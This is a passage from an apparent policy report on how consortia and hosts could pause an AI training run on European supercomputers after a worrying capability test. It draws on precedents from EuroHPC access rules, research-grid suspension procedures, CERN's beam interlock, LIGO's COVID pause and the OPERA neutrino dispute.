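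The publication rules add to the pressure to share. LUMI's terms require users to publish their research results unless they have agreed otherwise, and the 2021 regulation requires most users to take an open science approach to the knowledge they gain on the machines. A consortium could probably comply by publishing its methods and the alarming test result while withholding the weights. But a member that wanted the weights released could cite these rules, so members who wanted to withhold them would be safer with a written exception from the start. The Board defines the detailed open science rules, so it could provide such an exception for every project.

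### What the emergency power can do

Under Article 17(9) of the 2021 regulation, the Executive Director must, at the EU's request, give direct access to EuroHPC's supercomputers to projects that the EU considers essential in a crisis, for urgent health or climate work, or for its security and defence. The article includes no power to remove anyone from the machines.

An emergency project might still displace a job indirectly, because a busy supercomputer has few idle processors and the host may have to make room. The regulation leaves the details to the Board's access conditions. EuroHPC JU's *Documents*, a list of its publications, records a third amendment to its Access Policy in July 2024. If the policy did not specify which jobs to displace, the host would have to choose.

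It could avoid cancelling anything by giving the processors to the emergency project when the current training job ends and making the next training job wait. The run would pause, although nobody had judged the model dangerous, and would resume once the emergency work was done. The power is therefore a poor tool for stopping a run deliberately, since the EU would need a real emergency project to put in its place.

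The power could be more useful to the evaluators, who need processors to repeat their test. The EU could perhaps treat testing whether a model can attack water systems as essential to its security. The evaluators would then get priority on a EuroHPC machine while the consortium, the hosts and the Board were still arguing about the run.

### How a pause can use up the allocation

A project that pauses its run may lose computing time, even if everyone agrees to the pause. LUMI's *Resource cut-off policy* (2026) penalises projects that are slow to use their hours, so that others can have them. Six months after a project starts, LUMI checks how much of its allocation it has used. If the project was granted A hours and has used more than 0.4A, it keeps its full allocation. Otherwise LUMI reduces the total to 0.6A.

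A project with 1,000,000 GPU-hours that has used 300,000 at the six-month check therefore has its total cut to 600,000, leaving it 300,000 hours instead of 700,000. A project that had used 400,001 hours would lose nothing.

Because of that sharp threshold, a short pause can lose a project much of its allocation. Suppose that one host's part of the 60-day run needs the full 1,000,000 hours, or about 16,700 a day, and that the six-month check falls on day 25. If training continues uninterrupted, the project will have used about 417,000 hours by then and will keep its whole allocation. If the members pause on day 20 for the evaluators' two weeks, the project will have used only about 333,000 hours by the check. It will then lose 400,000 hours, or 24 days of training, because of a 14-day pause, and will have enough time left for 16 more days instead of 40.

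A well-prepared team could avoid this. It needs to use only about 67,000 more hours to pass the threshold, and it could use them to test the suspect checkpoint, which is what the pause is for. LUMI also gives at least a month's notice of a cut. But a team that noticed the problem on the morning of the pause would have a strong incentive to delay it by four days.

Replacing lost computing hours takes longer than most pauses last. According to *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* (2026), a guide from IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre, decisions on applications take up to four months for regular access and up to six months for the largest allocations.

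The cut-off applies only to non-industrial projects with regular or extreme-scale access, whether their hours come from EuroHPC or from a national share. It does not mention projects that the Board supports as strategic for the EU, which get their time by a different route. EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024), for example, gave two years of access to Destination Earth, an EU programme that simulates the planet, by endorsing the Executive Director's assessment of it. The 40 per cent threshold would apparently not apply if such a project paused at LUMI, though its grant would still have an end date.

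### OpenEuroLLM

These rules apply to OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that is building open language models for Europe's languages. Charles University in Prague coordinates its roughly twenty members, which include universities, companies and computing centres. In December 2025 the consortium received more than 10 million GPU-hours on four EuroHPC supercomputers. That is enough for roughly 100 days of training at the scale of Apertus, although the chips differ, so the comparison is approximate.

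A project with hours on four machines may not be using them all for one run. If it trains a different model at each site, a host that stops a job ends only that model's training. If the sites train copies of one model, the other three could continue more slowly, as in the example.

Charles University hosts none of the supercomputers, so its role as coordinator does not by itself let it stop a job. At each site, it would have to ask the researcher who submitted the job, an account manager or the host's staff. EuroHPC could change the conditions attached to the EU's share, but that would take time, and it has no operators who can stop a job directly.

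Some of the computing centres, including CSC and CINECA, are also members of the project. This could help them stop a run sooner, because a host that takes part in the research may hear about an alarming test result within hours. But CSC could argue for a pause as a member, lose the argument, and then stop the project's jobs anyway as the host of LUMI. Its partners would want CSC to justify this under a specific clause of the terms of use.

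The members' consortium agreement should settle who can order a pause on the project's behalf. EU research projects usually have a general assembly, in which every member has a vote, and a smaller group that manages the daily work. Projects normally keep these agreements confidential, so an outsider can't easily check whether either body may halt a run, how large a majority it needs or how soon it must meet. It is easier to find out when a host such as LUMI may suspend a researcher, because host terms are often public.

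### From AI factories to gigafactories

EuroHPC's AI factories combine supercomputers suited to AI with data facilities and support staff. They keep the usual arrangement, in which a host operates a machine that EuroHPC owns or co-owns, but the gigafactories will not. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) describes gigafactories with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips, compared with about 25,000 in the largest AI factory. EuroHPC presented the plans to industry in June 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *Info session AI Gigafactories*, 2026) and opened the call for tenders in July.

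Under the 2026 amendment, the EU will pay at most 17 per cent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment. Participating states must at least match what the EU pays. A private or mixed consortium of companies and other bodies will cover the rest and the running costs, and will operate the facility. Computing time is shared in proportion to funding, so the EU's share falls from as much as 50 per cent on a high-end supercomputer to at most 17 per cent on a gigafactory.

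For at least five years, EuroHPC will own a share of the equipment that corresponds to its contribution. The EU may instead agree to buy a guaranteed amount of computing time, in which case EuroHPC need not own any of the equipment. EuroHPC would then be a large customer, and a research consortium would use EuroHPC's hours without being a customer itself.

A gigafactory could have sites in several countries, but a single operating consortium must run them as one technical system. Persuading one operator to stop a run is simpler than persuading three independent hosts with three sets of terms, but if the operator refuses, there is no second host that might agree. Runs on the EU's share would presumably be the easiest to stop, since the Governing Board sets the conditions for that share. Those conditions do not apply to runs by the operator or its commercial customers, which could take up most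 of the machine.

Each gigafactory will have a public governance body with representatives of the Commission and the states that helped to pay for it. The operator needs this body's approval before it makes sensitive access agreements with organisations outside the EU, substantially changes its ownership, control or finances, or significantly changes the facility's strategic purpose. Apart from these matters, the amendment protects the operator's "management and operational autonomy". Training a model with a dangerous ability would not normally require approval. If the water-utility result came from a gigafactory, the governance body could ask the operator to pause but would have no obvious right to require it.

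The amendment makes it harder to withhold some models. The EU may give free computing time at AI factories and gigafactories to projects that develop open models at the frontier of AI, after a Europe-wide competition. The winners must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses in Europe. A winning team that found a serious danger late in training would have a legal duty to share the model despite having a good reason to withhold it. The team could perhaps meet this duty by offering supervised access on its own servers, since the amendment does not explicitly require publishing the weights. Companies that had expected to download the model might argue that such access is not enough.

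The hosting agreement for each gigafactory could still give public bodies more power over training runs. It must include "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" by the EU to protect its strategic interests and security. EuroHPC could use that requirement to negotiate a right to halt any run on the site, including a commercial one, when a test shows a serious threat to security. Bidders would probably resist a clause that let a public body interrupt their paying customers' runs. EuroHPC will have the most leverage before it signs the agreement.

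## How do research computing grids cut off a user or a site?

A European host can close an account on its own supercomputer within minutes, but the account's owner may be able to log in at a dozen other centres. Research computing grids routinely face this problem because they connect data centres that belong to different institutions, so that scientists can run jobs at any of them. One such grid, the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG), processes data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. It has more than 170 sites in over 40 countries (Crooks, Gabriel and Ellis, 2023, *Security Service Challenge SSC-23.03*). OSG, formerly the Open Science Grid, coordinates the American sites. A Nordic collaboration coordinates those in northern Europe, and EGI, a federation of national grids, covers the rest.

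The sites rely on virtual organisations, which are groups of researchers with a common purpose, to vouch for their own members, rather than vetting each scientist themselves. A site chooses which virtual organisations to support and gives them a share of its machines. Kouřil and Gabriel report in *Simulation of a large-scale security incident* that the virtual organisation for CMS, one of the collider's experiments, has 4,827 users and can run jobs at 52 of the sites that EGI coordinates. If each of those sites had to approve each user, they would need about 250,000 approvals.

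### Who may suspend whom

Many research infrastructures use the same basic rules for users, which come from WISE, an international community of security staff. GÉANT's *Acceptable Use Policy and Conditions of Use* contains the standard text, which an infrastructure may add clauses to but not reword. Under these rules, both the body that granted access and the provider of the service may suspend a user "without prior notice and without compensation, within their domain of authority".

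A site can ban anyone from its own machines, but it cannot expel a person from a virtual organisation or close their account at another site. GÉANT's *Service Operations Security Policy Template* says the site should tell affected users about a ban where appropriate.

A virtual organisation controls its list of members, and anyone it suspends loses access to all the resources the organisation uses, at every site. EGI's draft *Virtual Organisation Membership Management Policy* sets the standard of proof at "reasonable evidence" that someone has used the member's identity to break the rules, with or without the member's consent. A site that wants a member suspended everywhere must normally get the grid's security officer or operations staff to confirm the request. In an emergency, the virtual organisation may suspend the member first and get confirmation later.

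Newer rules leave virtual organisations less room to refuse a suspension request. GÉANT's *Template for a Membership Management Policy* requires the manager of a collaboration to act on any such request without delay. The 2023 rules of IRIS, a British research computing infrastructure, likewise require its communities to suspend a person promptly when the IRIS security officer asks. An earlier draft, LCG/EGEE's *VO Security Policy* (2005), went further by requiring the manager to suspend a member "in case of doubt" and investigate afterwards, but the edits still visible in the draft show that this sentence was deleted.

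The central security team has authority over the most participants, although it owns few of the machines. Under EGI's *e-Infrastructure Security Policy* (2016), a draft of the top-level rules, each site follows its own local policies, but the security officer may require any participant to take action to contain a security incident. WLCG's *Security Contacts* lists a February 2017 version of this policy among those that bind everyone on that grid.

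OSG leaves more to the sites. Under its guidance, the local security team is always primarily responsible for a site's security. OSG's own incident policy (Shah 2019, *OSG Incident Response Policies and Procedures*) does not cover incidents at the sites or in virtual organisations, but OSG can still remove a whole site or virtual organisation from the grid.

A centralised service does not need to divide authority this way. On the EOSC EU Node, a cloud service for European researchers, a single unit of the European Commission sets the conditions of access and suspends users who break them, under the Commission's *EOSC EU Node User Access Policy*.

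### An emergency suspension, step by step

Suppose a thief steals a physicist's credentials and uses them to mine cryptocurrency at several sites. An administrator at one site notices strange processes. EGI's incident procedure requires the site to alert its local security team, the national security officer and EGI's own incident team within four hours of discovery. The site then has a day to isolate the affected machines. The administrators must not reboot or power them off, because that would destroy evidence.

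An EGI security officer on duty receives reports of attacks. The officer works out whether the attack involves several sites and, if it is new, warns all of them. If the activity can be traced to an account, the officer adds the account to an emergency suspension list, contacts the virtual organisation and asks the owner whether the activity was legitimate.

The ban list starts on a server at CERN. National servers copy it from there, and sites copy it from the national servers. To test whether bans reach the national servers, the CERN server bans a new dummy identity every day, and EGI checks whether that identity has appeared on each of them. In 2022, EGI could not check the sites the same way, because their servers should not be open to the internet. It was considering sending jobs from banned identities to see whether any site would run them.

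The list is also a security risk, because an attacker who took over a national server could block every job sent to the sites that depend on it. A consortium that built a shared stop button would have to protect it from the same kind of misuse.

Sites, virtual organisations and the authorities that issue digital certificates can also act separately. A certificate is a file that proves a user's identity to the grid. EGI gives these delays and limits:

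| Who acts | When the ban takes effect | Where it applies | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Immediately | That site | Running jobs may continue |
| Virtual organisation | Within a week | All sites, for that organisation's work | Temporary passes already issued stay valid until they expire |
| Certificate authority | Within 48 hours | All sites | The authority may want proof that the owner lost control of the key |

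The fastest ban therefore has the narrowest reach, and it may still leave jobs running. EGI also asks sites to find the account's processes, save the contents of their memory, and then kill them.

Sites can find it difficult to tell whose work they are running, because large virtual organisations often send them "pilot" jobs, which start under a shared identity and then fetch work from many users. Banning the pilot's identity would stop the work of everyone in the organisation, so EGI advises against doing this immediately except in an emergency or when the organisation does not respond. The virtual organisation has to identify the user and block that person in its own system.

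The duty officer takes an account off the list once it is no longer a threat, usually after the owner has new credentials. For a stolen certificate, EGI's *User X509 certificates* sets the wait at about 24 to 36 hours after the certificate authority revokes it, when sites should already be rejecting it. A virtual organisation must notify whoever requested a suspension before it lets the member back in.

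The mechanism for central emergency suspension has existed for years, but EGI still lists its procedure as a draft that needs approval. Grids are also replacing certificates with tokens, which are short-lived digital passes. *Central suspension + token based workflows* treats how to ban a token's owner everywhere as unresolved.

### What happened in the drills

EGI tested the system in March 2023 with a simulated attack on CMS. One team ran fake malware at the sites under real CMS credentials. The defenders had to block two sets of credentials across 58 sites with 141 gateways for submitting work.

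Each site had four hours to send its first response, stop the malicious processes and ban the certificate, counting only office hours (09:00 to 18:00 local time). A site alerted at 17:00 on a Friday could meet all three targets by acting at noon on Monday, 67 hours later. In the consortium example, a host on the same timetable could let training run for nearly three more days after an alarm.

Crooks and colleagues report that central suspension worked wherever sites had installed it, but OSG was not part of the system. EGI and OSG had no clear procedure for handing the incident over to each other and needed daily meetings to stay coordinated. Problems with an earlier check of contact details had also made it harder to tell which sites were taking part. Two people coordinated the whole response, which the organisers called "heavily understaffed".

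Blocking an identity did not shut down the virtual machines (simulated computers on a cloud service) that the attackers had already started, so local staff had to suspend those separately. A training run may likewise continue after its user is blocked, if it no longer depends on the login that started it.

In January 2024 eduGAIN, which lets researchers use their home university's login at services abroad, ran a simpler test that measured only whether security contacts answered a message. It wrote to the contacts of 48 participants. Thirty answered within four hours and 34 within a day. Twelve did not answer during the five-day test.

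If three hosts were each as likely to respond within four hours as those participants, and did so independently, all three would respond in that time about 24 per cent of the time (0.625³). Hosts that already work together on a training run would probably do better, but a consortium can easily check by sending its own test message.

### Suspending a whole site

A site that fails to fix a serious weakness puts its partners at risk, because an intruder there may be able to move to other sites. EGI can suspend such a site from the grid, a step that a 2012 presentation by its security staff called the "weapon of last resort".

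After EGI's experts rate a software vulnerability as critical and publish a warning, sites have seven days to install a fix or take other protective measures. If a site does neither, the duty officer opens a ticket and gives it three more working days. If the site still does not comply, the officer may suspend it. A site that ignores every message can therefore stay on the grid for at least ten days, whereas a stolen account should be cut off within hours.

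The rule is used regularly. Cornwall's *EGI Software Vulnerability Group (SVG)* reports ten critical warnings in the months after 1 September 2025. EGI says officers do not usually penalise a site that is making a genuine effort, even if it misses a deadline.

Suspension cuts a site's links to the grid but leaves its machines running. Virtual organisations can no longer find the site's resources through the grid's directories, and EGI stops monitoring the site and accepting its usage records. The site's owner can still run local jobs. If a consortium suspended a host this way, the host would lose its links to its partners but keep its computers and any weights stored on them.

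A national grid or EGI's central staff can also suspend a site for other reasons, such as three months of poor performance. EGI's general suspension procedure requires at least three working days' notice, and the exact period is decided in consultation with the affected virtual organisations. Neither this procedure nor the one for critical vulnerabilities includes an appeal. A suspended site can apply for recertification, but this mainly checks whether it now meets the requirements, and may not help a site that disputes the original decision. The draft top-level policy leaves disputes to the grid's management. Individual users are slightly better off, since the draft membership policy calls for an agreed way to challenge a suspension.

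EGI's Executive Board and Council can order a suspension for reasons unrelated to software. In August 2022, the Executive Board decided to go ahead with suspending two Russian physics institutes, ITEP and IHEP, in response to EU sanctions (EGI, 2022). When the Board or Council makes such a decision, the general procedure allows stronger measures, including revoking the certificates of key staff. EGI can also disconnect an institution's login service, which prevents everyone there from using that login at other sites.

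### The attacks of May 2020

In May 2020, intruders broke into academic supercomputers across Europe. Many researchers had accounts on several machines and used cryptographic keys to move between them without typing a password, so an intruder who obtained a key could do the same.

The team running ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer in Edinburgh, disabled access on 11 May, according to Security Magazine's *British Supercomputer ARCHER Suffers Cyberattack* (2020). Data Center Dynamics reported that the group coordinating research computing in the German state of Baden-Württemberg announced the same day that five of its clusters had to shut down. The Jülich research centre also took its large machines offline.

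These were mostly decisions by individual centres about their own machines, and computation sometimes continued on machines that were "offline". ARCHER's notice, which The Cyber Post quoted, said that users could not log in or submit new jobs but that running and queued jobs would continue. A training run on ARCHER could therefore have continued until its queued jobs ran out, while its researchers were unable to log in and cancel it.

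*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) describes in detail how such a decision was made at the University of Bath. Davenport led the response for Balena, a university machine with 400 users. Bath had no specific plan for a security incident on Balena. A manager on paternity leave forwarded a warning about ARCHER at 23:23 on 11 May, under an unhelpful subject line. Staff began working on it together about 14 hours later and asked Davenport, the machine's academic lead, to take charge.

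They moved quickly once they had a leader. At 18:04 on 12 May the system administrator recommended blocking outgoing connections, and Davenport authorised it three minutes later. The next afternoon the administrator concluded that intruders had compromised Balena. The university's IT security manager agreed within half an hour, and by 15:27 the machine was offline.

It stayed offline for nine days. On 20 May the team decided to restart it with updated software, although they did not know how the attackers had gained full control and so could not be sure the update would keep them out. The next day a senior university official told Davenport that the university's executive would need a formal paper. Service resumed on 22 May.

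News of the attacks spread as much by chance as by planned channels. Jülich told the German branch of Cray, the supercomputer manufacturer, which told Cray's British branch, which told ARCHER's operators. Britain's regional centres mostly kept what they knew to themselves, and universities without a connection to one fared worse than Bath. Bath's mail system marked the team's incident emails as spam. On 15 May, four days after ARCHER closed, EGI's security team circulated a technical report on two of the attacks, according to Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020).

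### A stolen account and a disputed test

A physicist whose password has been stolen will usually welcome the ban, which barely affects the rest of the grid. In the day-20 example, however, the accounts belong to authorised researchers, and some of the seven institutions would resist a halt.

Evidence in a security incident can be incomplete too. Bath shut Balena down before understanding the attack, and never fully learned how it worked. But nobody at Bath had a reason to want the intruders to stay, so the team could act on a strong suspicion. If a consortium waited for everyone to find the water-utility test convincing, the run might finish first.

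The central ban list would also be the wrong tool under its own rules. *Emergency Suspension List* (Brillault, 2016) describes it as an emergency measure for security incidents only, aimed at compromised accounts. A duty officer who used it against the developers of a model that had not attacked anything would be going well beyond that purpose.

An individual host has more discretion. The WISE text allows suspension for "administrative, operational, or security reasons", even without a breach of the rules, whereas LUMI can suspend accounts only if it suspects one. The text also requires users to follow instructions about their use of the service immediately. A host could therefore order a job's owner to save a checkpoint and stop, which would be more effective than closing the owner's account and leaving the job to run.

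A consortium that submits all its jobs through one shared account would have the same difficulty as a virtual organisation with pilot jobs. A host that banned the account would halt the training run but might also block the evaluators' tests. Separate accounts for training and evaluation would avoid this with almost no extra work.

A consortium could adopt the grids' routine precautions more easily than their bans. It could appoint a duty officer reachable at weekends, and regularly submit a harmless job to check that each host can cancel it. It could also adopt the grids' rule on reinstatement, so that nobody could resume a run without first telling the people who asked for the halt.

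The closest precedent for the disputed decision is the route through EGI's Executive Board, which can weigh reasons that a duty officer cannot. But someone may have to act before the board can meet. The 2016 draft policy lets a participant break the rules in an unforeseen emergency if the exception is as small as possible, documented and limited in time. The most senior manager who can be reached quickly enough must authorise the exception, and the security officer must hear about it as soon as possible. Under a similar clause, a host could pause the day-20 run for, say, 72 hours without first proving that the model was dangerous, and the members would have to decide within that time whether to extend the pause.

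## How do physics collaborations stop an experiment or hold back a result?

Research computing grids developed largely to serve physics experiments, and the institutions behind those experiments have faced decisions much like the one on day 20. They have stopped shared instruments at short notice and argued over whether to announce a result that some of them doubted. CERN has also shut out partners that helped pay for its collider.

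### The laboratory and the collaborations

CERN is a laboratory that European governments founded in 1954. Its 25 member states each have one vote on the CERN Council, which sets policy and appoints the Director-General who runs the laboratory. CERN owns the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and CERN staff operate it.

The experiments at the collider are separate organisations. ATLAS and CMS, the two largest, are collaborations of universities and institutes from dozens of countries, which paid for most of each detector and built many of its parts. Each collaboration has a board that elects a spokesperson to lead the work, and every member institution has a vote on it. The spokesperson relies mostly on persuasion, because most of the physicists work for somebody else. *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*, an AFP report in Dawn, puts CERN's research community at about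 17,000 people, most of whom work from their own institutes.

LIGO, which detects gravitational waves, has a similar division. Caltech and MIT run the LIGO Laboratory, which operates two detectors in the United States, while a much larger collaboration analyses the data. LIGO observes jointly with Virgo, a detector in Italy at the European Gravitational Observatory (EGO).

CERN is like the host of a computing consortium, and each experiment is like a consortium that uses its machine. An experiment's collaboration can vote to stop recording data, but it has no vote on whether the collider runs. The experiment can still stop the beam, because its detectors send signals to the collider's protection system.

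### How the beam interlock works

CERN switched off the LHC on 29 June 2026 for an upgrade and plans to restart it in 2030. While the collider ran, two beams of protons circulated in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring. At the design energy, each beam would store 360 megajoules, about as much as 80 kilograms of explosives (Wenninger, 2016, *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC*). Depositing a hundredth of a joule per cubic centimetre in one of the magnets is enough to stop it superconducting. A stray beam can damage equipment within a fraction of a millisecond, too quickly for a person to intervene.

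CERN therefore relied on the beam interlock, a network of electronics that allows beam only while every connected system sends a permit. If any one permit is withdrawn, the interlock removes the beam. In 2010, *The CERN Beam Interlock System*, by Puccio, Castañeda Serra and colleagues, reported about 230 connections from about 20 systems. Wenninger later gave the number of inputs as 189.

The inputs cover the magnets, the vacuum valves, the system that controls entry to the tunnel, and about 4,000 monitors that detect particles escaping from the beam. An experiment can withdraw its permit if the rate of particles in its detector gets too high. Operators can also stop the beam with a button.

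If a magnet's power supply fails and the beam begins to drift, protons hit the surrounding equipment and produce a shower of other particles, which a nearby monitor detects. The monitor's electronics add up the signal over twelve periods, ranging from 40 microseconds to 84 seconds, because a short, intense loss of protons and a weak, persistent one can both do harm. Each period has its own limit, which also depends on the beam's energy (Sakharov, 2026, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*).

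If the signal exceeds any of these limits, the permit switches off. One of the controllers around the ring then interrupts a 10-megahertz signal that normally circulates continuously, and the loss of this signal triggers the dump system. Fast magnets steer the beam out of the ring and into a ten-metre block of carbon, the only part of the LHC that can absorb it.

*Fast Failures in the LHC and the future High Luminosity LHC* (2020) gives the timing of a beam dump. The dump request takes up to 100 microseconds to reach the dump system. The system then waits up to 89 microseconds for a gap in the beam and needs another 89 to empty the ring. The total is at most 278 microseconds, or about three laps of the ring, plus the time to detect the fault.

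The beam runs only while a continuous signal is present, so a cut cable also stops it. Puccio and colleagues calculated that the interlock had a 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ chance per hour of dumping a healthy beam, or about once in 46 days of operation, and a 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ chance per hour of missing a necessary dump, or about once in 35,000 years.

These figures cover only the interlock, and the systems that feed it can also raise false alarms. In 2012, false alarms from all the protection systems together caused about 14 per cent of the dumps above injection energy, the energy at which protons enter the ring (Wollmann, Schmidt and colleagues, *Machine Protection at the LHC*). From 2015 to 2018, there were 8 to 18 false dumps a year during collisions, or 2 to 4 per cent of all dumps in that phase (Zerlauth, Antoine and colleagues, *Operational Performance of the Machine Protection Systems of the Large Hadron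 Collider*). The two sets of figures cover different phases of operation, so the real improvement may be smaller than it looks.

### Who sets the limits, and who restarts the beam

CERN's engineers based the limits on measurements. In one experiment, they fired protons at a stack of metal plates and found that damage to copper began at about 2 × 10¹² protons. They then used simulations to help estimate how many protons a beam could contain without damaging the machine. This safe number is proportional to E^−1.7, where E is the beam's energy. The LHC's design energy is about 16 times its injection energy, so the safe number is roughly 100 times smaller at design energy than at injection.

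Operators setting up the machine with a safe beam may mask, or temporarily ignore, about half of the interlock's inputs, but nobody can mask the rest. If the beam grows beyond the safe size, the masked inputs automatically count again. The original definition of a safe beam proved too strict for some setup work, so CERN introduced looser definitions for that work.

Changes to the protection settings go to a panel with one representative for each main protection system. The panel sends its recommendations to CERN's management, and Wenninger reports that management has almost always accepted them. An operator who wants to change the limits because of false alarms therefore has to convince specialists first.

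After a dump, the beam can return only when all the required permits have been restored. Software checks the interlock before every fill, and after an emergency dump it also verifies that the signals travelled as intended. Filling the ring takes about ten minutes and acceleration another twenty, so the experiments can often have collisions again within hours. Under early plans for the interlock, an experiment that triggered a dump would also block new beam until it had assessed the cause.

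CERN restarted the collider more cautiously in 2015, after a shutdown of more than 18 months. Operators increased the number of proton bunches in steps. *Commissioning of the Machine Protection Systems of the Large Hadron Collider*, by Wollmann, Schmidt and colleagues, reports that each step required three successful fills with a total of 20 hours of collisions. Experts on every relevant system then had to approve the next increase.

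### Stops that people decided

An interlock responds only to the dangers it has been set up to detect. In late September 2012, CERN changed the magnet settings in the lines that feed the LHC but did not adjust the protective blocks there to match. For about seven weeks, beam entered the ring with reduced protection. When staff noticed the error on 19 November, they stopped the physics programme to correct it.

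Earlier that year, laboratory tests had revealed a possible fault in the power supply to the dump system's triggers. If the fault had occurred during operation, nobody could have dumped the beam. The fault had not yet occurred in the LHC, but CERN halted the machine until engineers had installed a device to monitor the supply. A training consortium could adopt the same rule and pause a run if it learned that one host's cancel command did not work, even if the model seemed harmless.

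CERN paused the LHC again for about 48 hours in August 2016, after a magnet showed signs of an internal short circuit. Engineers investigated, adjusted the protection settings in that part of the ring, and ran the collider until the winter, when they replaced the magnet. The evaluators in the example want a similar pause, although their investigation would take two weeks.

CERN can sometimes reduce a danger without stopping the LHC. In November 2015, one of the carbon blocks that absorb dumped beams began to leak the nitrogen around it. Operators immediately limited the beam to 12 bunches, which the block could safely absorb even if it lost all its nitrogen. The LHC had been running with up to 2,244 bunches. A training run has no obvious equivalent, because using fewer processors would produce much the same model, only later.

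LIGO and Virgo's third observing run began on 1 April 2019 and was due to end on 30 April 2020. On 23 March 2020, the two collaborations agreed to suspend it within a week because COVID-19 was spreading, according to EGO's *LIGO-Virgo O3 suspended* (2020).

The heads of LIGO's two observatories proposed an exact time to stop observing, and the LIGO Laboratory's management team adopted it after discussing it with the run coordinators (Raab, 2020, *LIGO ending observing operations*). Observation ended at 17:00 UTC on 27 March, four days after the agreement. Raab's memo gives the reason as minimising risk to staff, the public and the science.

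The collaborations used part of the remaining time for calibration measurements needed for the data, and one observatory could continue technical work until the following Monday. EGO's director regretted stopping when Virgo had just reached its best sensitivity, but he put people's health first. The suspended run never resumed, and LIGO did not observe again until a new run began in 2023.

Four days was quick for so many institutions, but the decision was unusually easy because everyone could see the danger and governments were already restricting work. Waiting also did not make the detectors themselves more dangerous, whereas a model that keeps training for four days may become more capable.

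### OPERA and the loose cable

The OPERA collaboration had a harder disagreement in 2011 because its physicists differed over whether their own evidence was good enough. OPERA timed neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed, over the 730 kilometres from CERN to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have.

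The team estimated the random error at 6.9 nanoseconds and the error from equipment and methods at 7.4 nanoseconds, for a combined error of √(6.9² + 7.4²), or about 10 nanoseconds. The result was six times as large, so it was very unlikely to be due to chance. An unknown fault in the equipment was still possible, and some members wanted several more months of checks.

OPERA voted in early September on a proposal by its spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, to release a preprint and present the result at seminars before submitting it to a journal. A majority agreed, according to Physics World's *‘Tension’ emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011), but about ten senior members declined to sign the paper. One of them, Caren Hagner, who led the Hamburg group, said, "There are so many things that people outside can't check." Their refusal showed other physicists that the team was divided, but OPERA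 still announced the result on 23 September.

The sceptics were right to ask for more checks. Measurements in December showed that a faulty optical-fibre connection had delayed a timing signal by 73 nanoseconds, ten times the equipment error that the team had allowed for. Reich (2012) explains in *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* that a fault in the master clock partly cancelled the delay, and that the two faults together accounted for the missing 60 nanoseconds.

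In March 2012, the board of member institutions held votes of no confidence in Ereditato and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero. Cold Facts' *OPERA leaders step down* (2012) gives the count as 16 against the pair and 13 in favour, with several abstentions. This fell short of the two-thirds majority required to remove them, but both resigned.

Ereditato defended releasing an "uncomfortable" result so that others could examine it. This policy is reasonable for a measurement, since physicists can publish a correction, but poor for the weights of a possibly dangerous model, which nobody can take back once they are released. The consortium in the example could apply OPERA's approach to the test result alone, inviting outside experts to examine it while keeping the weights private.

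The case also suggests a weakness in the evaluators' plan to repeat their test for two weeks. OPERA had data from more than 16,000 neutrino events, and collecting more data with the same faulty connection would not have exposed the error. Likewise, if the simulated water utility has an unrealistic flaw, the model may exploit it in every repetition. The evaluators would learn more if a second team built its own simulation.

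### The papers that waited for an author list

A majority was enough for OPERA to publish despite objections. At the LHC, a dispute about authorship delayed papers whose physics was undisputed. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the experiments had to decide whether and how to list Russian institutes in their papers' author lists. Research Professional News' *A physics experiment in Japan is allowing Russian co-authorship* reported that researchers estimated dozens of ATLAS papers were waiting. CERN's research director, Joachim Mnich, said the laboratory was carefully studying the submission of papers with Russian co-authors.

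The experimental teams decided in spring 2023 to leave the Russian institutes' names off the author lists, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). The Japanese experiment's team removed every author's affiliation to avoid singling anyone out.

A consortium could accidentally create a similar veto over its model. If its agreement required every release to carry the names of all seven members, one member could block a release by refusing to let its name be used. If members could remove their names instead, an objector could signal its disagreement, as OPERA's dissenters did, but could not block the release. Members may see the clause about names as a formality, so they should check which effect it has before they sign.

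### How CERN ended cooperation with Russia

CERN's Council, not the experiments, decided whether Russian institutes could continue to take part. On 8 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, it suspended Russia's observer status. In June it moved towards ending cooperation completely, and on 15 December 2023 it made the final decision to do so.

The CERN Council ended cooperation with Russia and Belarus by declining to renew its agreements with them. CERN says such agreements normally last five years and renew automatically unless one side gives at least six months' notice. Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024, two years and nine months after the invasion of Ukraine. EGI's board, by comparison, had decided by August 2022 to suspend two Russian institutes from its computing grid.

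In the meantime, staff of Russian institutes who held CERN passes in the spring and summer of 2022 could continue working until the agreement expired, but CERN would issue no new passes, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024). Russia had helped pay for the LHC, according to The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia*, but this did not secure its institutes a permanent place.

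The first of two large exceptions was for Russian scientists employed by institutes in other countries, because the Council's decision depended on a person's employer, not nationality. In 2024, a CERN spokesman said the decision affected fewer than 500 people and that about 90 Russians had moved to other laboratories and could continue. A rule based on employers would spare a consortium the trouble Anthropic had in sorting people by nationality, since each member knows whom it employs.

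The other exception was the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international organisation near Moscow with 16 member countries and its own agreement with CERN. The Council decided not to end that agreement, but CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* says that the restrictions of March 2022 remain in place, including one that bars CERN and JINR scientists from sitting on each other's councils and committees. The exception mattered because several hundred of the roughly 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes who worked at CERN before the invasion belonged to JINR. Physics Today reports that some CERN researchers wanted to condemn the war, while others hoped that science could keep communication open.

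CERN could wait for the agreements to expire because its reasons were political and the Russian physicists did not endanger the collider. A consortium with the same six-month notice period could not exclude a member during a 60-day run.

### Would an interlock work for a training run?

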